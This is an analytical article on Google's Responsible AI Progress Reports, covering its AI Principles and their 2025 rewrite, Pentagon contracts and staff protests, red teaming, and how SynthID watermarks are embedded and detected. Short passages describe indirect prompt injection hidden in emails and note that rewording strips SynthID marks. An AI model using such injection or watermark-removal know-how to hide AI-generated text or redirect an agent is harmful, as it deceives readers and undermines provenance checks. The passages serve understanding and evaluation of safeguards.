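# Google's Responsible AI Progress Report

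## What the report is, and the yearly reports before it

The Responsible AI Progress Report is Google's yearly account of how it governs and tests its artificial intelligence (AI) and tries to limit the risks. Google has published two editions under this name. The first, Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), came out in February 2025 and has 17 pages. The second, Google's *Progress Report* (2026), came out in February 2026 and has 16. Laurie Richardson, the company's vice president for trust and safety, signed both forewords. She announced the second edition with Helen King, vice president for responsibility at Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Google's main AI models. Their blog post of 18 February, *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026), described the report as an account of how Google applies its AI Principles.

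Google writes the report voluntarily and decides what goes into it. Neither edition carries an auditor's statement. Outsiders have assessed some of what the report describes. In the 2025 edition, for example, Google cites an outside firm's "mature" rating for the AI of Google Cloud, the division that sells computing services to other businesses. But that rating covers a product line, not the report itself, and readers have only Google's word for most of the report's figures.

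Red teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. A model card is a short public document that gives a model's intended uses, limits and test results. Google researchers proposed the format in a 2019 paper. A launch review is the internal check in which Google decides whether to release a model or product.

Google treats the report as the continuation of a series it began in 2019. The earlier reports had the narrower purpose of showing how the company was keeping commitments it had made in 2018.

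### The AI Principles of 2018

Those commitments were the AI Principles, Google's published statement of how it would develop and use AI. They opened with seven objectives. Google wanted its AI to benefit society, to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, to be safe, to be accountable to people, to respect privacy, to meet high scientific standards, and to be available only for uses in keeping with the other six. Then came four kinds of application that Google said it would not pursue:

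1. technologies likely to cause overall harm;
2. weapons, and other technologies meant mainly to injure people or to help directly in injuring them;
3. surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
4. technologies whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

The objectives mostly describe effort (Google "will seek to" or "will strive to" do something), so it is hard to tell when the company has broken one. The four exclusions are firmer but not absolute. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reprints the full text. Under the first exclusion, Google could still proceed with something that carried a material risk of harm if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The second depends on a technology's principal purpose or implementation, so it could allow general-purpose software that an army buys.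 Google noted below the list that the list might change, and in February 2025 it replaced the whole text with a version without a list of exclusions.

Google's reviewers found the third exclusion hard to apply because it requires someone to define the accepted norms of surveillance. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) describes an attempt to do this with Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy on business and human rights. They concluded that any acceptable surveillance technology must pass at least four tests: legitimacy, legality, necessity and proportionality. Google then piloted a procedure in which reviewers consider first the end use, then the type of user, such as a government or a private company, and finally the safeguards that could reduce the harm. The series rarely shows in more detail than this how a one-line promise becomes a decision procedure.

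### The Progress Updates, 2019 to 2023

Google's *Reports* page lists an AI Principles report for each year from 2019 to 2021. Updates for 2022 and 2023 followed.

By 2021 the system they described had three tiers. Product teams, with their own privacy and safety specialists, formed the first. Review committees and a central team, Responsible Innovation, formed the second. The top tier was the Advanced Technology Review Council, a rotating committee of senior executives that took the hardest cases and set policy across products. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) gives many figures for this system, most of them about activity. More than 19,000 employees had taken training on the principles in two years, and more than 6,000 had tried a set of online puzzles about them. The report also includes a few admissions that company reports often omit. Google said it had changed how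 it reviews research papers, and had assigned personnel specialists to certain sensitive departures, after "a prominent researcher" left.

Google reported only that its central team conducted "hundreds" of reviews in 2022. A review could end in approval, approval with recommendations, or a more thorough rework, and Google reported that most projects got approval if they applied the reviewers' suggestions. Reviewers were to think of risk as the size of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency. They also had to weigh the harm of *not* launching, for instance when a diagnostic tool might help patients who currently go without one.

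The 2023 update has the firmest number in the series. Google wrote that AI Principles reviews had more than doubled that year, to more than 500, which suggests a 2022 total somewhere around 250 or below. Google reviewed every generative AI project, and it named the areas that got particular attention:

- government-related uses, and projects with a social impact;
- systems that recommend, personalise or rank;
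- surveillance, and technology that identifies people by their faces or other bodily traits;
- products that bear on people's health, money, schooling or jobs;
- technology that serves as critical infrastructure;
- projects on the environment;
- wearables, "ambient" computing and technology that responds to emotion.

The doubling is hard to interpret because most of the 2023 reviews concerned putting generative models into products, and Google was doing far more of that than a year earlier. The total could therefore rise without any one project getting closer scrutiny. Google did not say how many of the 500 reviews led to approvals, changes or refusals. Neither edition of the Responsible AI Progress Report gives a comparable count, so the series of review figures ends with 2023.

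Google's totals for research papers are inconsistent from year to year. In 2021 it claimed more than 500 papers on "responsible innovation" since 2018. In 2023 it pointed to a database of more than 200 publications on responsible AI since 2012, and the figure in the 2025 edition is "over 300". Presumably the categories differ, but readers still can't judge from these figures whether the research effort grew.

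### What the reviews changed

The updates are most informative when they name a project and describe how the reviewers handled it. The most detailed example, in the 2021 update, is software that judges whether a person is a good credit risk.

People at Google had regarded credit scoring as a likely source of algorithmic unfairness since 2017. In 2019 a Google Cloud committee that reviews new AI products considered the issue. The committee assesses a proposal's opportunities and harms under each of the AI Principles, discusses them in a live meeting, and produces a plan to make the product consistent with the principles. It concluded that no plan would be sufficient in this case, because a creditworthiness product built with the data and technology of the time could have unequal effects by gender, race and other characteristics, and so could conflict with the principle on unfair bias. The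 committee reviewed the decision in mid-2020 and upheld it.

A bank could still ask Google Cloud to build such a system to order. These requests went to a second committee, whose four senior executives all had to agree. In 2020 the committee reviewed several proposals for custom credit work and declined many of them. Based on these decisions, Google Cloud adopted a general policy of pausing custom development in this area until it could mitigate the risks appropriately. Google reported that the pause was still in force in late 2021.

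This is good evidence that a review could lead Google to turn down business, at least in those years. The account includes the committees, the dates, the principle at stake and the outcome, and a customer or journalist could have checked whether Google Cloud was selling such a product. However, "many" refusals implies that the committee let some deals through, and Google gave no figure for either group. Google also did not say how much mitigation would be enough to lift the pause.

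In 2018 the executive council backed Google Cloud's proposal not to offer a general-purpose facial recognition service until it had worked through the policy questions. Years later the council approved a much narrower tool that recognises celebrities.

The main case of 2022 was a delay to Imagen and Parti, two Google systems that generate pictures from written descriptions. Reviewers worried about fake images of real people, among other harms, so Google blocked the systems from depicting people at all, even in internal tests. Employees who tried them were disappointed, particularly because competitors' systems had no such limit. Researchers then generated 20,000 synthetic faces to test whether an existing classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) could identify the photorealistic ones. It worked well enough for Google to allow people in the images as long as no face looked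 like a photograph. Google still did not release Imagen to the public, because its own tests showed a bias towards lighter skin and towards Western gender stereotypes in pictures of different professions.

The hold did not last long. A year later, Google described a watermarking feature for Imagen that some of its cloud customers were already using. It had also weighed the danger of deepfakes against the value of generating photorealistic people for small businesses and creators, and had decided to make the technology available with filters and strict testing.

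Google handled large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in a similar way. In 2021 the executive council allowed research on them to continue "cautiously" but ruled out any launch without a full AI Principles review. By the end of 2022 one of them, LaMDA, had been through eleven reviews, though the number doesn't show what the reviews changed. Google launched its chatbot Bard in early 2023.

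The clearest example of a review in the 2023 update is Universal Dubbing, a service that translates the speech in a video and adjusts the speaker's lips to match. The same technique could produce convincing deepfakes. Research with the University of Arizona had found that realistic dubbing helped non-native English speakers learn faster, and reviewers approved the project for research and education, with access limited to authorised partners. The update includes no refusal comparable to the credit case, so Google's published examples went from refusal in 2021 to conditional approval in 2023. The change may reflect better safeguards, greater commercial pressure or just a different choice of examples, and the updates do not give enough information to tell which.

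### The 2024 paper, and how the fifth report led to the sixth

Google's *End-to-end responsibility* (May 2024) describes a four-phase "lifecycle" that the company says it follows for its AI. In the Research phase, staff study possible harms and ways to measure them. In the Design phase, Google sets content policies and builds safeguards, including watermarks, into its products. The Govern phase covers risk assessment, red teaming and monitoring. Google assesses a model on its own and again when a team puts it into a product, since the risks may differ. The Share phase covers what Google publishes or passes to others, such as model cards and technical reports.

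The paper includes recent examples for each phase, but no count of reviews and no case in which a review stopped a project. Google did not number it as one of the yearly reports. In the foreword, Richardson mentions five years of annual reports and describes the paper as building on them.

Google numbered the reports by the year each one covers. Croak and Gennai (2023), in *Responsible AI*, a post from January of that year, called the 2022 update the fourth, and Google called the 2023 one the fifth. The report of February 2025 covers 2024, and Google's *Responsible AI*, the blog post that announced it, calls it the sixth and the "2024" report, although more than a year had passed and the lifecycle paper had come out in between. For the next edition, Google switched to the year of publication and announced a "2026" report, mostly about events of 2025. As a result, no report in the series has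 2025 in the title Google uses for it.

### Where the responsible-AI teams sat

The teams behind the reports also changed. Google founded Responsible Innovation in 2018, with about half a dozen full-time staff, to put the AI Principles into practice, and the team became the central office for ethics reviews. In 2022 Google enlarged the team and moved it into the company-wide Office of Compliance and Integrity. Google said it wanted more centralised governance across all product areas, and called the move a sign of maturity. The reviewers' new risk framework drew on the compliance office's methods. By the end of 2023 Google was making AI reviews part of its general system for managing business risk.

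A larger reorganisation followed in April 2024. Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced in a note to employees, *Building for our AI future*, that the Responsible AI teams in Google's research division would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently moved to Trust and Safety, Richardson's department, where the company was putting more money into testing. Pichai expected these changes to make accountability clearer and strengthen the feedback loop between models, products and users. The note as a whole was about making decisions simpler and faster.

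Pichai did not mention Responsible Innovation, and the team's name does not appear in the 2024 paper or either edition of the Responsible AI Progress Report. Marian Croak, who led Google's responsible-AI research group, and Jen Gennai, the director of Responsible Innovation, had presented the 2022 update. Richardson signed the reports from May 2024 onward.

There is a reasonable case for the new arrangement, since people who study a model's harms can do more about them while the model is still in development. But they also work for the organisation whose models they study, a drawback that Pichai's note does not discuss. The arrangement was not permanent. In August 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), Google was about to move a responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation.

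## The rewritten AI Principles and the dispute over military use

On 4 February 2025 Google published a blog post announcing the 2025 edition of the Responsible AI Progress Report, an updated Frontier Safety Framework (Google DeepMind's protocols for severe risks from its most capable models) and a new version of the AI Principles. The new version removed the list of applications that Google would not pursue. Google did not mention the deletion in the post. It wrote that it was updating the principles "to focus on three core tenets", and the words "weapons" and "surveillance" do not appear in the post.

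### The two texts compared

The tenets are bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Most of the 2018 objectives remain under one of them, usually in fewer words. The table compares the main clauses of the 2018 text with those of the version of Google's *AI Principles* in force since February 2025.

| Subject | 2018 | Since February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits and risks | Google proceeds where likely benefits "substantially exceed" foreseeable risks | Almost the same test, with "substantially outweigh" |
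| Unfair bias | A separate objective, with a list of sensitive characteristics such as race, gender and income | A few words in a clause on testing and safeguards |
| Accountability | Feedback, explanations and appeal; human direction and control | Human oversight, due diligence and feedback; nothing on explanations or appeal |
| Privacy | Notice, consent and control over the use of data | A general promise to promote privacy and security |
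| Tools with many uses | Google weighs four factors, including scale and likely use | No equivalent |
| Weapons | Excluded if the principal purpose or implementation is to injure people or directly facilitate injury | No equivalent |
| Surveillance | Excluded if it violates internationally accepted norms | No equivalent |
| International law and human rights | Excluded if the technology's purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles | Oversight, due diligence and feedback "to align with" those principles |

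Google's 2018 principles already weighed benefits against risks, both in the first objective and in the exclusion for technologies likely to cause overall harm. But they also ruled out some projects, such as weapons, regardless of their benefits. Without the exclusions, the decision to pursue a project depends almost entirely on weighing its benefits against its risks.

Google also weakened its clause on international law. In 2018 it ruled out technologies whose purpose conflicted with international law. It now promises "appropriate" oversight and due diligence to align its work with international law, "user goals" and "social responsibility". A company could keep that promise just by having a process. Google was somewhat firmer in the blog post, where it wrote that its work would "stay consistent with" principles of international law. The post also keeps a version of one of the four factors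 from 2018, which is whether a job needs custom research and development or relies on general-purpose technology that is already widely available.

### A targeting tool under each text

Google wrote the 2018 exclusions after a dispute over its part in Project Maven, in which the US Defense Department (the Pentagon) used AI to analyse drone footage for targeting. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that employees protested, some resigned, and Google chose not to renew the contract.

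Under the 2018 text, a reviewer would first apply the weapons exclusion, which covers tools whose principal purpose is to injure people or directly facilitate injury. Custom targeting software has that purpose, so the reviewer would reject it even if it might save many soldiers or a competitor would build it instead.

Under the 2025 text, the reviewer has to estimate the tool's benefits and risks. The benefits might include fewer strikes on the wrong people and a stronger defence for a democratic ally. The risks include misidentified targets, pressure to approve strikes faster than anyone can check them, and later use by a government with different aims. The reviewer would also look at human oversight. International law would not settle the question, because the laws of war permit attacks on military targets. Google would take into account that the tool is custom work, but it has not explained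 how much that counts. Two careful reviewers could both follow the principles and reach opposite answers.

This makes it harder for outsiders to check whether Google keeps its commitments. In 2019, proof that Google had built such a tool would have been enough to show that it had broken one. Today outsiders would need to see how Google weighed the case, and neither edition of the Responsible AI Progress Report contains an assessment of a military project.

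Judging each case has some advantages over applying a fixed rule. The weapons exclusion might have barred software that checks a list of planned strikes for hospitals and schools, which could save lives but arguably facilitates the strikes that go ahead. The exclusion was also easy to avoid, since the army could have bought general-purpose image recognition from Google and built a targeting tool itself.

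Google took on sensitive government work while the exclusions were in force. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) describes Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract that Google and Amazon signed with Israel in 2021. The contract barred both companies from denying service to particular government entities. Google has said the work is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence. The Next Web reported that Google also won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract in December 2022.

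### Google's reasons

Google gave three reasons for the rewrite. AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people use. The G7, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies had produced shared standards. And there was a global competition for AI leadership, which Google thought democracies should win. It wanted companies and governments with democratic values to build AI that protects people, promotes growth and "supports national security".

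The point about general-purpose technology is a fair reason to revisit a list of applications, but a weaker reason to delete the weapons exclusion, which depended on a technology's main purpose and so left most general-purpose products alone. The appeal to shared standards doesn't justify the deletion, because an organisation can build weapons while following Google's own example, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary US government guidance on how to organise risk management.

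Only the geopolitical reason directly concerns military work. If democracies need the best AI for their defence, and only a few companies can supply it, a blanket refusal by one of those companies harms that defence. The argument is coherent, but Google did not write its main condition into the principles. The 2025 text has no rule about which governments Google may serve, and it does not contain the word "democracies".

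### What the yearly reports tell readers

In the 2025 edition, Google refers to its "updated AI Principles", names the three tenets and says that it weighs benefits against risks. The foreword says the update reflects what Google is learning as AI advances. The edition does not mention that Google removed parts of the 2018 text. A year later, Google covered the update in one sentence, writing that it had updated the principles "last year" to reflect its latest understanding of opportunities and risks.

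Neither edition discusses military or intelligence uses of Google's AI. The 2025 edition uses the phrase "national security" to describe the expertise of some of the specialists Google consulted about AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of molecules. It also mentions research on government-backed attackers who try to misuse AI. Among government partnerships, the 2026 edition gives the most space to one with the United Kingdom on science, education and safety research.

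This omission is harder to defend in the 2026 edition, which mostly covers 2025. In July 2025, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". In December 2025, according to The Next Web, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff that ran on Google's Gemini.

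### The agreement for classified work

In March 2026 Google deployed Gemini agents on the Pentagon's unclassified systems. On 28 April a Pentagon official confirmed an agreement covering classified networks, as Bloomberg reported in *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), and Google said that it had amended its existing contract. The department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, then announced agreements with eight companies. Its press release of 1 May, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, describes the permitted use as "lawful operational use" and the work as part of a strategy for warfighting, intelligence and enterprise operations.

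The terms of Google's agreement are known mainly through the technology news site The Information, whose report Reuters summarised in *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026):

- The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose".
- Google must help to adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request.
- The contract describes mass surveillance at home and autonomous weapons, including their choice of targets, as uses for which the system is not meant and "should not be used" unless people keep "appropriate" oversight and control.
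- Google gets no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions.

The wording on weapons and surveillance is narrower than the 2018 exclusions. It covers only domestic surveillance, a limit the 2018 exclusion did not have. It allows target selection with "appropriate" human oversight, so an army could use Gemini much like the hypothetical targeting tool. The wording may also be unenforceable, since experts told Nolan that the Pentagon has no binding obligation to respect these limits. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, read the terms as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that block lawful government uses. Bullock thought OpenAI's contract gave a firmer guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance, but cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of it.

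Google might have been able to sign such an agreement under the 2018 principles by arguing that Gemini's main purpose is not to injure anyone. But reviewers would have had to consider Gemini's likely use, and Reuters notes that classified networks handle work such as mission planning and weapons targeting. Google's promise to change filters on request would also have weakened any claim that it was supplying only a standard product.

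The Pentagon has said that it has no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that operate without human involvement, but that it wants to be free to use AI for any lawful purpose. After Anthropic, the developer of Claude, refused to drop its restrictions on those two uses, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. Google therefore had a competitor's example to follow if it wanted to refuse, but also reason to expect that refusing would harm its business.

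### Protest and reply

On 27 April more than 600 employees asked Pichai to reject the deal. The organisers said the signatories included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The signatories worried that once their work was on classified systems, they could not know how the military used it. Their objection "includes lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance but extends beyond", as quoted in Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026). Google signed the deal at four o'clock that afternoon, according to Bloomberg's source.

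Google's spokesperson told Reuters that the company remained committed to the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight. The spokesperson called access to Google's commercial models, on industry-standard terms, "a responsible approach to supporting national security". This statement draws the same distinction between general-purpose and custom work as the February 2025 post. The distinction fits access to a standard model reasonably well, but fits the 2025 contract for military prototypes much less well. Google told employees in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to do so. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the memo did not explicitly acknowledge the agreement, and that many colleagues had not heard of it.

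By early May the letter had about 1,000 signatures, according to the same researcher, and Google had not changed its position. A former employee who resigned over Project Maven told Nolan that staff had less influence than in 2018 because layoffs had weakened their position and because Google had made it harder to organise by shutting down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network.

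Several opponents of the deal left Google, including Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind who had spent two months trying to prevent it. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner writes that senior managers insisted Google would not give in, and that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, maintained after the signing that the AI Principles "haven't changed". That is true of the test of benefits against risks, which Google has barely altered since 2018, but not of the exclusions. In June, Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that a Google director had also resigned over the defence contracts.

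Investors had no more success than employees. At the June 2025 annual meeting of Alphabet, Google's parent company, shareholders voted down three proposals for reports on AI's risks to free speech, public welfare and human rights, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech* (2025). A 2026 proposal asked the board to report on how gaps in its oversight of customer and user data could lead Google's products or cloud services to facilitate surveillance, censorship and profiling. It won 6.03% of the vote, according to PRI, an international network of investors.

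That figure understates support among ordinary shareholders, because one class of Alphabet stock carries ten votes per share. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates that without those shares, support for a separate proposal on equal voting rights would have risen from 31% to 96%. If the holders of those shares also voted solidly against the surveillance proposal, a little under a fifth of the remaining votes supported it, so it would still have failed by a wide margin without them.

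The contract remained non-public. In July, Senator Warren's office wrote to the department about possible misuse of the tools and how the department informs Congress and the public about their use (*Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026). In September, Biddle reported that The Intercept had obtained OpenAI's contract for classified networks and was still waiting for Google's.

Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who worked on making electricity grids more efficient, resigned in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. In a letter to colleagues, quoted in Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026), she argued that racing to deploy AI agents in present conditions would be "a net evil". She also challenged Google's attempts to stop former staff from speaking out, and by November, according to Breese, she had helped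 force the company to reverse its position.

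## What the February 2025 report discloses

The 2025 edition mainly describes processes. Google organised it around the four functions of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework: govern (set rules and decide who approves what), map (work out what could go wrong), measure (test for it) and manage (reduce and monitor the risks). Google described the report in its announcement as "now based on" the framework, but wrote in the report that its approach "reflects key concepts" in such guidelines. The second, looser wording seems more accurate, because a company can use the framework's headings without committing to any particular test or limit.

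### From policy to launch

Suppose a team at Google wants to release an app that makes videos from written prompts. Under "govern", the underlying model must meet requirements on training data filtering, performance and Google's content policies, and its developers must document how they trained it. The app must meet separate requirements that depend on its users and its output. It would need a "robust provenance solution" so that people could recognise its videos as AI-generated, and it might also need parental controls if minors could use it. Executives with expertise in responsible AI then review the test results, the safeguards and the remaining risks, and decide whether to launch. After the launch, Google carries out further assessments to find risks that the safeguards missed.

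Google does not say how many executives must agree or what evidence would lead them to refuse. The report has one paragraph on the Frontier Safety Framework.

In "Map", Google identifies the risks to test for. It draws on its own research, outside experts it meets at workshops, and "trusted testers" who get secure early access. It sorts the risks into a taxonomy that covers safety, privacy, security, transparency, and accountability. Reviewers use the taxonomy to decide which risks matter for a given launch. The report describes the taxonomy in a paragraph but does not include it, so outsiders can't check it for gaps.

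The report puts most of the testing methods under "measure". Google has two main red teams. The AI Red Team looks for security flaws by imitating hackers, using intelligence about real attackers. The Content Adversarial Red Team tries to get products to produce harmful content. Outsiders also test Google's systems at hacking events such as DEF CON and can earn rewards for reporting flaws. Google also trains AI agents to attack its other AI systems. It has used these agents to estimate how vulnerable its systems are to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as an email.

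Evaluations are more structured tests that deal mainly with risks Google already knows about. Before launching Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, Google tested whether the model could spread copies of itself, help with cyberattacks, harm children or manipulate people through persuasion. After a launch, Google repeats some tests to check that a product still follows its policies. It also checks whether problems found in one product appear in others.

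People cannot grade all these outputs, so Google increasingly uses "autoraters", AI systems that judge other systems' answers. An autorater may share the blind spots of the model it grades, and Google does not report how often its autoraters agree with human graders. It mentions research on using "more capable models" to rate less capable ones, but the paper it links to, *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, addresses the opposite and harder problem.

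The report lists its safeguards under "manage". Safety filters block harmful outputs, system instructions specify how a model should behave, and safety tuning trains it to give answers that follow Google's guidelines. Google also releases products in stages. NotebookLM, a research and writing assistant, went first to its own team and then to a wider group inside Google. Fifty trusted testers then kept diaries of their use, Google opened a waiting list in the United States, and the product eventually reached more than 200 countries and territories. Google credits user feedback with making NotebookLM safer but does not name any problems the testers found.

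### AlphaFold 3

The report's best worked example is AlphaFold 3, which predicts molecular structures. Its predictions could speed up the search for new drugs, but they might also help someone develop a biological weapon.

While developing AlphaFold 3, Google consulted more than 50 outside experts in fields such as DNA synthesis, virology and national security. It then carried out an ethics and safety assessment with external experts, who considered the likelihood and impact of each potential risk and benefit. They compared the model with resources scientists already had, including other AI biology tools and the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures. This comparison matters because a model adds little danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere. A council of senior Google staff reviewed the assessment and gave further feedback.

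Google released the model in May 2024. Scientists can use most of its capabilities for free through an online server, or obtain the code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Google says it monitors the model's adoption and impact, but it has much less control over copies people run on their own computers.

The steps are sensible, and consulting 50 experts is a serious effort, but Google does not report what the experts concluded, whether they disagreed, or whether the council changed anything. It also does not explain in this edition which capabilities it left out of the free server, or why. By contrast, in its 2021 account of credit scoring, Google named the principle at stake and the decision that followed.

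### What the figures measure

Google puts most of its headline figures on one page. The number of red-teaming exercises appears later.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Over 300 research papers | Activity: publications on responsibility and safety |
| $120 million for AI education and training | Spending that Google has committed |
| Over 150 content red-teaming exercises | Activity: tests carried out, not flaws found |
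| 19,000 security professionals took a self-assessment | Use of a Google questionnaire about AI security risks |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification for the Gemini app, Google Cloud and Google Workspace | Result: the products' management processes meet an international standard |
| "Mature" rating for Google Cloud AI | Result: an outside firm's view of readiness for the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 |

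Only the last two are results. Google does not name the firm that gave the "mature" rating in the text, but the linked URL identifies it as Coalfire, a cybersecurity company. Both results concern how Google manages AI. Neither shows how often its models fail, since a company with excellent procedures could still release a model that gives dangerous answers.

The red-teaming figure would be more informative if Google also reported how many serious flaws the exercises found and how many it fixed before launch. Similarly, Google writes that evaluation results for Gemma, its family of open models, were "within acceptable thresholds", but the report includes neither the results nor the thresholds.

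Google also leaves out four numbers that would help readers to judge the whole system:

- how many launch reviews it held (it had reported more than 500 reviews for 2023);
- how many launches it refused or delayed;
- how many incidents occurred after launch;
- how often its models break its content policies.

Publishing a yearly total of refused launches would not help attackers. Google has reason to keep some other details private, because a full description of a flaw could help them.

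Two months later, Google disclosed slightly more about outside testing in a submission to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that monitors a G7 code of conduct on AI. Google (2025) wrote that external groups, including a government body, had designed their own tests for Gemini 1.5. Some worked full-time and others one or two days a week. When asked whether it uses incident reports to identify risks, Google answered "Yes" but again gave no count.

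### Marking AI-generated content

Provenance is the record of where a piece of content came from. Google's main provenance tool is SynthID, which puts imperceptible watermarks in AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The text version is the easiest to explain because *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) publicly describes its method.

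A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability and then picks one at random. SynthID changes only the random pick. It draws several candidates from the model's probabilities and pairs them off in a knockout tournament. In each round, a secret key combined with the last few tokens gives each candidate a new score of 0 or 1. The higher score wins each match, with ties settled at random.

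Suppose the next word is equally likely to be "cold" or "chilly", and the key gives "cold" a 1 and "chilly" a 0. In a one-match tournament, "chilly" wins only if the system draws it twice, which happens a quarter of the time, so "cold" appears 75% of the time instead of 50%. In other contexts, the key gives "chilly" the higher score just as often, so neither word becomes more common on average and readers don't notice a difference.

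A detector that has the key can recalculate the scores without running the language model. It takes their average over the whole text:

Score = (sum of the scores of all tokens in all rounds) ÷ (number of tokens × number of rounds)

Ordinary text should average about 0.5 and watermarked text somewhat more. Long passages give clearer results because chance matters less. The method works poorly when the model has little choice of words, as in much computer code, because the candidates are nearly all the same.

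Dathathri and colleagues tested whether the watermark harms quality by comparing users' ratings of about 20 million live Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not. Between the two groups, the rates of positive and negative ratings each differed by no more than 0.02%, which was not statistically significant.

#### Thresholds and errors

Someone has to decide how high the detector's average must be for a text to count as watermarked. Google explains in the 2025 edition that with two thresholds, a detector can classify text as "watermarked", "not watermarked" or "uncertain". The following invented figures show the trade-off for 1,000 essays by students and 1,000 by Gemini.

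| Average score | Students' essays | Gemini's essays | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.53 | 10 | 560 | Watermarked |
| 0.51 to 0.53 | 210 | 390 | Uncertain |
| Below 0.51 | 780 | 50 | Not watermarked |

With a single threshold at 0.53, the detector would wrongly flag 10 students and miss 440 of Gemini's essays. With the threshold lowered to 0.51, it would miss only 50 essays but wrongly flag 220 students. With both thresholds, it would wrongly flag 10 students and miss 50 of Gemini's essays, but give no verdict on 600 of the 2,000 essays.

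Even a 1% false-positive rate can be too high when few texts are AI-generated. If Gemini wrote only 100 of 10,000 student essays, the upper threshold would catch about 56 of them and wrongly flag about 99 of the others, so most flagged essays would be human-written.

Google does not state in either edition which thresholds it uses or what error rates they produce. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that no company that has deployed a text watermark has disclosed how it calibrates its detector. According to *TextSeal* (2026), one type of SynthID detector, which learns from examples, has no guaranteed limit on false positives. *Watermarking* (2026) proposes a calibration method with separate limits for wrongly attributing a text to an AI system and wrongly clearing it.

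#### Independent tests

Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source version of SynthID on two openly available models. At a 1% false positive rate, their detector caught 39% of 200-token watermarked passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token ones. It did little better than chance on code. They found no loss of quality in watermarked prose, but watermarked code was slightly less correct on one of the two models.

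Research on watermarks of this kind generally finds that they survive light editing if enough of the original wording remains. Thorough rewriting or translation usually removes them. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports that rewording removed nearly all the SynthID marks that the detector had found. The detector also returned "uncertain" for 80% of texts and wrongly flagged 5.4% of unmarked ones, including a standard typing-test sentence.

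None of these tests used Google's deployed system, which may perform better, but they suggest that SynthID is more useful for recognising long, unaltered text than for catching someone who wants to hide a text's origin. Dathathri and colleagues themselves wrote that no text detection method is foolproof.

#### Metadata and tools for checking

C2PA is a standard for attaching signed metadata to a file to record its origin and edits. The metadata can hold much more information than a watermark and can also authenticate real photographs, but it is easier to lose, for instance when someone takes a screenshot. In the 2025 edition, Google reported that Search, Ads and YouTube were adopting the latest version of the standard. By the 2026 edition, Google had built C2PA into the Pixel 10's camera app and added it to images from its Nano Banana Pro model.

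The 2026 edition also describes new ways for the public to check content. SynthID Detector, a website announced in 2025, lets users upload a file to find out whether Google's AI tools made or modified it. People can also check images and videos in the Gemini app. Backstory, an experimental tool, is meant to identify whether an image is AI-generated, even without a watermark, and show how websites have used the image. The edition gives no error rates for any of these tools.

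Content may still be AI-generated if a SynthID check finds no watermark, because the watermark may be too weak to detect or another company's model may have produced the content. European Union rules have required providers to mark AI-generated content since August 2026, and Anthropic now uses a watermark based on SynthID's text method. But Nemecek and colleagues note that each company uses its own keys and that there is no shared detector.

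Google has also broadened its claims about coverage. In 2025 it wrote that the outputs of its generative products "typically" carry a watermark, and in the foreword to the 2026 edition it writes of embedding provenance signals into "every synthetic output". Even if every output does carry a signal, the results for code suggest that some of those signals would be practically undetectable.

### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

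The 2025 edition says that Google "regularly" publishes model cards and technical reports, and that the cards can help policy leaders assess a model's safety. Events tested one of the report's claims seven weeks after it came out.

On 25 March 2025 Google released an "experimental" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. In the announcement, *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025) wrote that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". The newsletter Transformer called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and pointed out that the announcement never mentioned safety.

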